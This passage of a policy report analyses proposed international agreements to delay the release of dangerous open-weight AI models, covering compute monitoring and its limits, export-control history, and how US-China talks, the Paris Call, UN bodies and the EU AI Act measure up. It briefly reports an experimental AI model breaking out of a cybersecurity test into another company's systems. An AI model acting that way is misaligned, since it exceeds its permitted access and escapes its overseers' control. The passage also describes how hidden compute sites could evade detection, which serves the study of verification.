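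Finding existing chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can usually detect a site with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because it draws 10 megawatts and has conspicuous cooling equipment. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found all the sites above that size in its test but missed all four below it. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. If someone deliberately hides a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

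Ownership records help only partly. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Monitoring can find the largest AI projects, but it can't establish that no others exist. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in four months, as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, a cluster well below the size that satellites reliably find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that developers may learn to spread one large training run across many small sites.

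This would weaken an agreement on publication less than it would weaken a ban on training. A secret military project is unlikely to publish its model. The likely publishers are companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Amazon, which advertise their models and whose governments know where they are. To monitor these companies, inspectors need a reliable list of who has trained what more than they need a worldwide search.

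| Obligation | What chip monitoring shows | What else inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large training runs | Most runs at large known sites | Staff interviews, whistleblowers |
| Test before release | Whether a test ran, but not whether it was honest | Shared tests and a repeat after release |
| Withhold weights until the agreed date | Almost nothing, since uploading a file takes little computing | Export records and a watch on hosting sites |
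| Protect weights from theft | Almost nothing | Security audits |
| Leave safeguards in place | Almost nothing, since removing them is too small a job | Checks by hosting sites |
| Give other countries access | How much capacity serves customers | Reports from the users |

Publishing a model leaves no useful trace in a data centre, but it cannot be hidden for long, because people can use the file only if they can find it. A release is therefore easy to detect, but only once it is too late to prevent. The most useful checks are those that give warning, such as requiring companies to register releases in advance, or giving employees a protected channel to report that their company has skipped its tests.

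Some of these checks could start soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as feasible now, although it takes many people and doesn't provide continuous coverage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answers trusted servers nearby, since no signal travels faster than light. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more ambitious design, which would put a device that both sides trust on the link between a data centre and the outside world. It would record traffic so that inspectors could later compare it with the operator's declarations.

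Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checking. Three are technical and use security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The researchers expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until much more research is done. They study only work that uses thousands of chips for months, so even the finished system would not catch a small team removing a model's safeguards.

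### Encryption and intrusion software

Governments have twice tried to control the international spread of software that can protect or endanger computers. In the 1990s, American companies generally needed permission to export strong encryption. But PGP, Phil Zimmermann's free program for encrypting email, spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Its supporters later printed the source code as a book, which the rules did not restrict, and people in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Meanwhile, foreign companies sold products that American companies could not freely export. The US government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

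The controls on encryption failed because one country restricted something that others could easily copy or make for themselves. An agreement on AI would face the same difficulty if it left out a country with capable developers. But a good programmer could write an encryption program at home, while a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Because AI has far fewer possible suppliers, a common rule that countries apply before a model is published has a much better chance of working. The rule will become harder to maintain as training gets cheaper.

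The second attempt began in December 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate export controls, added an entry on "intrusion software". The members wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. The entry covered technology for developing software that gets past a device's defences, technology that security researchers also study and exchange when they report a flaw.

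When the United States proposed rules to apply the entry in 2015, researchers and security companies protested that they might need a licence to warn a foreign colleague about a vulnerability. The government withdrew its proposal and asked the other members to change the text. In 2017 the members exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, and the American rules took effect in 2022.

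This history suggests that the first draft should include the exemptions for defenders, and that defenders should be able to comment on it. China's draft catalogue already proposes requiring a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Similar wording in an agreement could delay the repairs that the waiting period is meant to allow. The agreement should instead restrict the publication of a model's weights and let people share the flaws the model finds.

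### How far an agreement should reach

A narrow agreement would cover only models that tests show have serious hacking or biological abilities. The analysis above supports this option most directly, because these are the abilities for which the harm to both countries is most likely to exceed the gain from publishing. The agreement would not restrict military uses, hosted services or most open models. Its main difficulty is that developers don't make hacking models separately from programming models, so a narrow rule might soon cover every leading open-weight model.

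*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, proposes broader controls. It compares AI chips to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. States would track the chips, protect the weights of the most capable models and keep both away from terrorists. It also predicts that rival powers will deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

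The nuclear comparison is helpful for chips, which are scarce physical objects. It is less helpful for weights, because leaked weights can be copied for everyone, while lost uranium can't. Toner's objection also applies, because a given ability needs less computing every year. The threat of sabotage could also make an agreement harder to verify, since a government that tells inspectors where its data centres are also tells a possible attacker.

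Others would keep models open and put the effort into defence. Commey's model provides the strongest argument for this. Under its baseline assumptions, serious attackers have a 61% chance of obtaining a substitute for a restricted model within a year, while defenders without access have a 50% chance. Publishing immediately would give both groups access, raising the attackers' chance by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. Restriction can thus delay a hospital's security team more than a foreign intelligence service.

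But casual criminals with no other source would gain the full 100 points, and the National Cyber Security Centre's account of attacks in the autumn of 2026 suggests that cheap, routine attacks matter. Commey compares continued restriction, a head start for defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with almost no safeguards. Each is best under some assumptions, and the results depend strongly on the range of values allowed. Governments can therefore use the model to identify what they should measure before choosing, but it doesn't show that openness is safer.

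The most far-reaching proposal is to halt the development of more capable models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) builds on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a fortieth of what Llama 3.1 405B used. The AI Futures Project has proposed slowing development so that superintelligence arrives no earlier than 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland wants an immediate pause in research as a signal to China, followed by negotiations.

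A halt would stop new dangerous abilities from appearing in both closed and open models, leaving less to argue about when a model is published. It is also by far the hardest option to verify. Scher argues that limits on chips would fail without limits on research, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. But researchers used less computing power than eight H100s provide to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models, and Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable.

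Scher's list of 28 possible checks includes interviews, lie detectors, sting operations and software that monitors researchers' computers. Some of these would be a serious sacrifice for a free society. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because of the benefits of AI, and prefers to slow development enough for safety work to keep up.

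People who fear that AI will escape human control have good reason to find the narrow agreement inadequate, because a company could obey it while building a dangerous system that it never published. But the narrow agreement is the least demanding for countries that don't trust each other, and it needs several things that a broader one would also need, including common tests, a register of large training runs and inspectors whom both sides accept. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* similarly argues for starting with chip exports, where governments could find out which verification methods work before anything more important depended on them.

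## How existing arrangements measure up

By December 2026, no international arrangement restricted the publication of model weights. The United States and China, whose companies could make such a restriction work, had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents. The European Union had binding rules for open-weight developers, but could enforce them only in its own market.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

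Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks that followed as the two countries' first on AI under the Trump administration. When the leaders met again in Washington in September, they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

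The two governments published nearly identical texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text calls AI "SI", short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for it. The Chinese text keeps "AI", although the White House said both sides had agreed to the new term.

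The Trump-Xi summit confirmed a channel for AI dialogue that the two sides had already negotiated. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before, and American officials had announced the plan before the leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

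The texts leave out most of what officials would need to know to use the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who will staff it, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

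Countries may disagree about which AI incidents they should report to each other. In the summer, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. China might want to hear about an escaped model at once, while American officials might see a matter between two American companies.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to proposing common tests. China's public summary of the dialogue doesn't list the sharing of test methods.

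Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi had called for more coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither account mentions the publication of model weights.

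Bessent did bring up Chinese models, calling some of them "dangerous" and saying that people were using them in cyberattacks. He described the technological lead of American companies as the best defence. This policy relies on staying ahead of open-weight models instead of asking China to restrict them. It may protect organisations that get the better American models early, but it does little for anyone else.

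The meeting also showed how little the two sides are offering each other. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy under licence. If so, offering more H200s would not persuade China to accept much restraint. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

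### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signers promise outside testing of models "where appropriate" and promise to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

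The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. China's absence matters most for published weights. Even a company that signed could publish a dangerous model without outside testing if it judged that testing was not appropriate.

The Call is still useful in one respect, because it includes companies as well as governments, and companies usually learn about an incident first. Under the US-China channel, a developer would have to tell its own government, which would then decide whether to tell the other government.

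### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence without recommending particular policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every member state. Its first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI or can make binding decisions.

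Every country belongs to the General Assembly, including the many that use open-weight models but build none. But in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, who were approved 117 to 2. The resolution that set up the Dialogue lists the development of open AI models as a topic for discussion, alongside safety and help for countries with little AI capacity. Many governments at the UN therefore see open models mainly as something to promote.

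The panel could still help with an agreement on weights by producing estimates that both Washington and Beijing accept, such as how far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones or how fast hospitals repair their systems. Each government has reason to distrust figures from the other's institutes.

Secretary-General António Guterres asked for much more on 23 November 2026, when he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent oversight would provide the verification that the other arrangements lack. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to persuade governments to negotiate. A framework would also bind only the countries that accepted it.

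Four days earlier in Shenzhen, Trump had rejected global AI regulation and warned that rules could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### China's own organisation

China formally launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. *Regulating open source* (2026), by Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, describes the organization as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to offer developing countries an alternative to Western-led bodies. Trivium doubts that it will gain much influence, because China has started and abandoned many such platforms.

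Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, most of them in the developing world. These partnerships show which countries China hopes to attract to the organisation, though a partnership isn't the same as membership.

The organisation is more likely to spread open weights than to restrict them. In his speech at the conference, Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI, and Trivium thinks Beijing wants to use the popularity of Chinese models to get other countries to rely on Chinese technology. Xi also called for new laws and systems for monitoring risk. Trivium took this as a hint of tighter control over releases, and China's draft export catalogue followed in October.

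If China ever agreed to limit the most dangerous releases, it would need something to offer the countries that had come to depend on its models. It could also use the organisation to give them hosted access.

### The testing institutes and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union formed an international network in November 2024. The members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. They run tests together and try to make their methods comparable. The first joint exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, which suited the purpose because it is an open-weight model that members could run without its developer's help.

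The British and American institutes have gone further in their joint work on Kimi K3's cyber abilities, which comes close to the common test an agreement would need. The network has no authority over releases, though. Its members can help defenders prepare by reporting that a published model is dangerous, but they can't require a developer to submit a model for testing before release or wait for the results.

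The Wassenaar Arrangement offers less. Its members apply shared control lists, each under its own laws. The lists cover intrusion software and some powerful computers, but they have no entry for AI model weights.

Adding an entry for model weights to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists would not cover published weights, because a general note excludes software and technology "in the public domain". Members would also have to change that exclusion. They decide by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any change, which is one reason several other members have coordinated recent chip controls outside the Arrangement. China is not a member.

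### The EU's rules for open models

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. A free download counts. Such companies have four basic duties:

- to keep technical documentation for regulators
- to give information to businesses that build on the model
- to have a policy for complying with European copyright law
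- to publish a summary of the training data

The Act waives the first two duties for open models. It also exempts their foreign developers from appointing a representative in the EU. The reasoning is that people can examine a published model for themselves, so its developer needs to explain less. But they can't work out what data went into it, so the copyright policy and the data summary are still required.

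To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that require some users to get a separate commercial agreement. Amazon's Ergo probably doesn't qualify, because larger companies need Amazon's agreement before they can sell it as a service.

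The waiver ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also protect the weights from theft, though this makes sense only until they are published.

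The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets or will meet the threshold. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for models that will be open, because developers have more trouble complying once the weights are out. The waiver ends for the same reason. Openness makes a dangerous model easier to examine, but it doesn't make the model safer or let anyone recall it.

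The threshold misses some strong models. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet DeepSeek reported that V3 did better than the Llama model on most tests. The Commission could designate a model like V3, but it would have to notice the model first.

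Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The Centre for Future Generations reported in July 2025 that Mistral, the French open-weight developer, had committed to it. The Code concentrates on safeguards before release, and it exempts a model from its security measures if a more capable one is already free to download. Each strong open release can therefore lower the protection closed developers must give their own weights, as it did under the withdrawn American Diffusion rule.

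### A developer outside Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

Suppose a company with no office, staff or money in Europe publishes a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and ignores the Act. The Commission can test the model without the company's help, because it can download the weights like anyone else. It can then order the company to reduce the risks or withdraw the model, and fine it for refusing. But collecting the fine would be hard, and withdrawing the original file would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

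The Commission has more leverage over a company that wants European customers. Moonshot, for example, sells subscriptions to its own service and could lose its European subscribers. A company could avoid this leverage by excluding Europe in its model's licence, as Meta did with Llama 4. In that case, under the Commission's guidelines, a business that builds the model into a product for the European market can become responsible for the model itself.

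The law can thus be enforced against a hospital or bank that uses the model openly but not, in practice, against a criminal with a copy on a rented server. The Commission could ask Hugging Face to take the model down, but the Act's duties for models fall on their providers, not on the sites that host them.

The Act therefore has the most effect before publication, when a developer that cares about the European market still has a reason to test its model. If a developer doesn't care about that market, the Act can be enforced only after the model is published, which is too late.

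### What is missing

The table compares these arrangements with what an agreement to delay the release of dangerous weights would require. A dash means the arrangement has no known provision of that kind for AI models.

| Arrangement | Release threshold | Common tests | Delay | Protection against theft | Checks on compliance | Response to violations | Something in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
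| US-China dialogue and channel | – | Sharing of methods, on the US agenda | – | – | – | – | – |
| Paris Call | – | Outside tests "where appropriate" | – | – | – | – | – |
| UN panel and Dialogue | – | – | – | – | – | – | Help for poorer countries, under discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | – | – | – | – | – | – | Cooperation with China |
| Institutes' network | – | Joint exercises | – | – | – | – | – |
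| Wassenaar Arrangement | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, for extra duties only | Tests required, but each developer runs its own | – | Until publication | Commission can test models and demand documents | Fines, withdrawal from the market | Access to the EU market |

Governments have thresholds, but they use them for different purposes. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations triggers testing duties. The thresholds in China's draft catalogue determine which models need an export licence, and the secret American threshold leads to a voluntary preview for the government. None sets a level of danger above which a developer must withhold a model's weights.

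No country has to warn another before a release. Suppose a company in Hangzhou plans to publish a model next month that can break into a typical company network. Under the interim rules, it has to register with the Chinese ministries, and if the model is large enough and available in Europe, it also has to notify the European Commission. Neither the ministries nor the Commission has to tell the US government, the Indian government or the hospitals that would need to prepare. The US-China channel covers incidents, so officials might not use it until after an attack. An American company with the same plan wouldn't have to tell the US government.

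Existing arrangements also provide no way to verify a developer's promises across borders. The Centre for Future Generations complained in 2025 that Meta had released its latest open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, and that outsiders couldn't check whether any company followed such a framework. The European Commission can now demand evidence from companies in the EU market, but inspectors from one country can't observe tests in another.

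The American and Chinese governments could close these gaps, but their dialogue on AI has almost no substance. The EU already has much of what an agreement would need in its rules, but the developers are based elsewhere.

### The case for leaving the gaps

Some of these gaps are deliberate. In 2024 a US Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, studied open weights and advised the government not to restrict them for the time being, but to collect evidence and build the ability to act later. A threshold written that year would probably have been based on the number of operations used in training, which V3 soon showed to be a poor measure of ability.

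Defenders of openness add that restrictions would concentrate power without stopping the spread of dangerous models. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere and questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Open models also give academics who study attacks an alternative to closed models. Hall cites Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, who says these academics have much more trouble getting special access to closed models than those who study defence.

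The American and Chinese governments both have reasons to resist limits on AI. Trump said in September that he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". He considers rules a threat to the American lead, while China gains influence from the models it gives away. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

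A loose arrangement can also be easier to use than a strict one, because an official who can send a warning without admitting a violation may send it sooner. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report, thought the September steps were worthwhile because working groups can stop problems from escalating. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

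These are good arguments against a broad restriction on open models, and against fixing a threshold before anyone can measure the danger well. Stoica's objection to restricting American developers is also valid, but it is a reason to include China in an agreement, not to give up on one. Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence will arrive while governments can still act on it. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published, and the first clear evidence of danger could be an attack that uses one.

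The arguments are weakest against common tests and a duty to warn. Neither would stop a company from publishing a model, and both would produce the evidence that the American agency wanted. But companies guard their release dates, and a government that receives a warning could use it to press for a delay or to help a domestic competitor. The two sides could limit these risks by sending warnings only for models that pass an agreed test of hacking or biological ability, and by sharing the test result and planned release date, but not the model.
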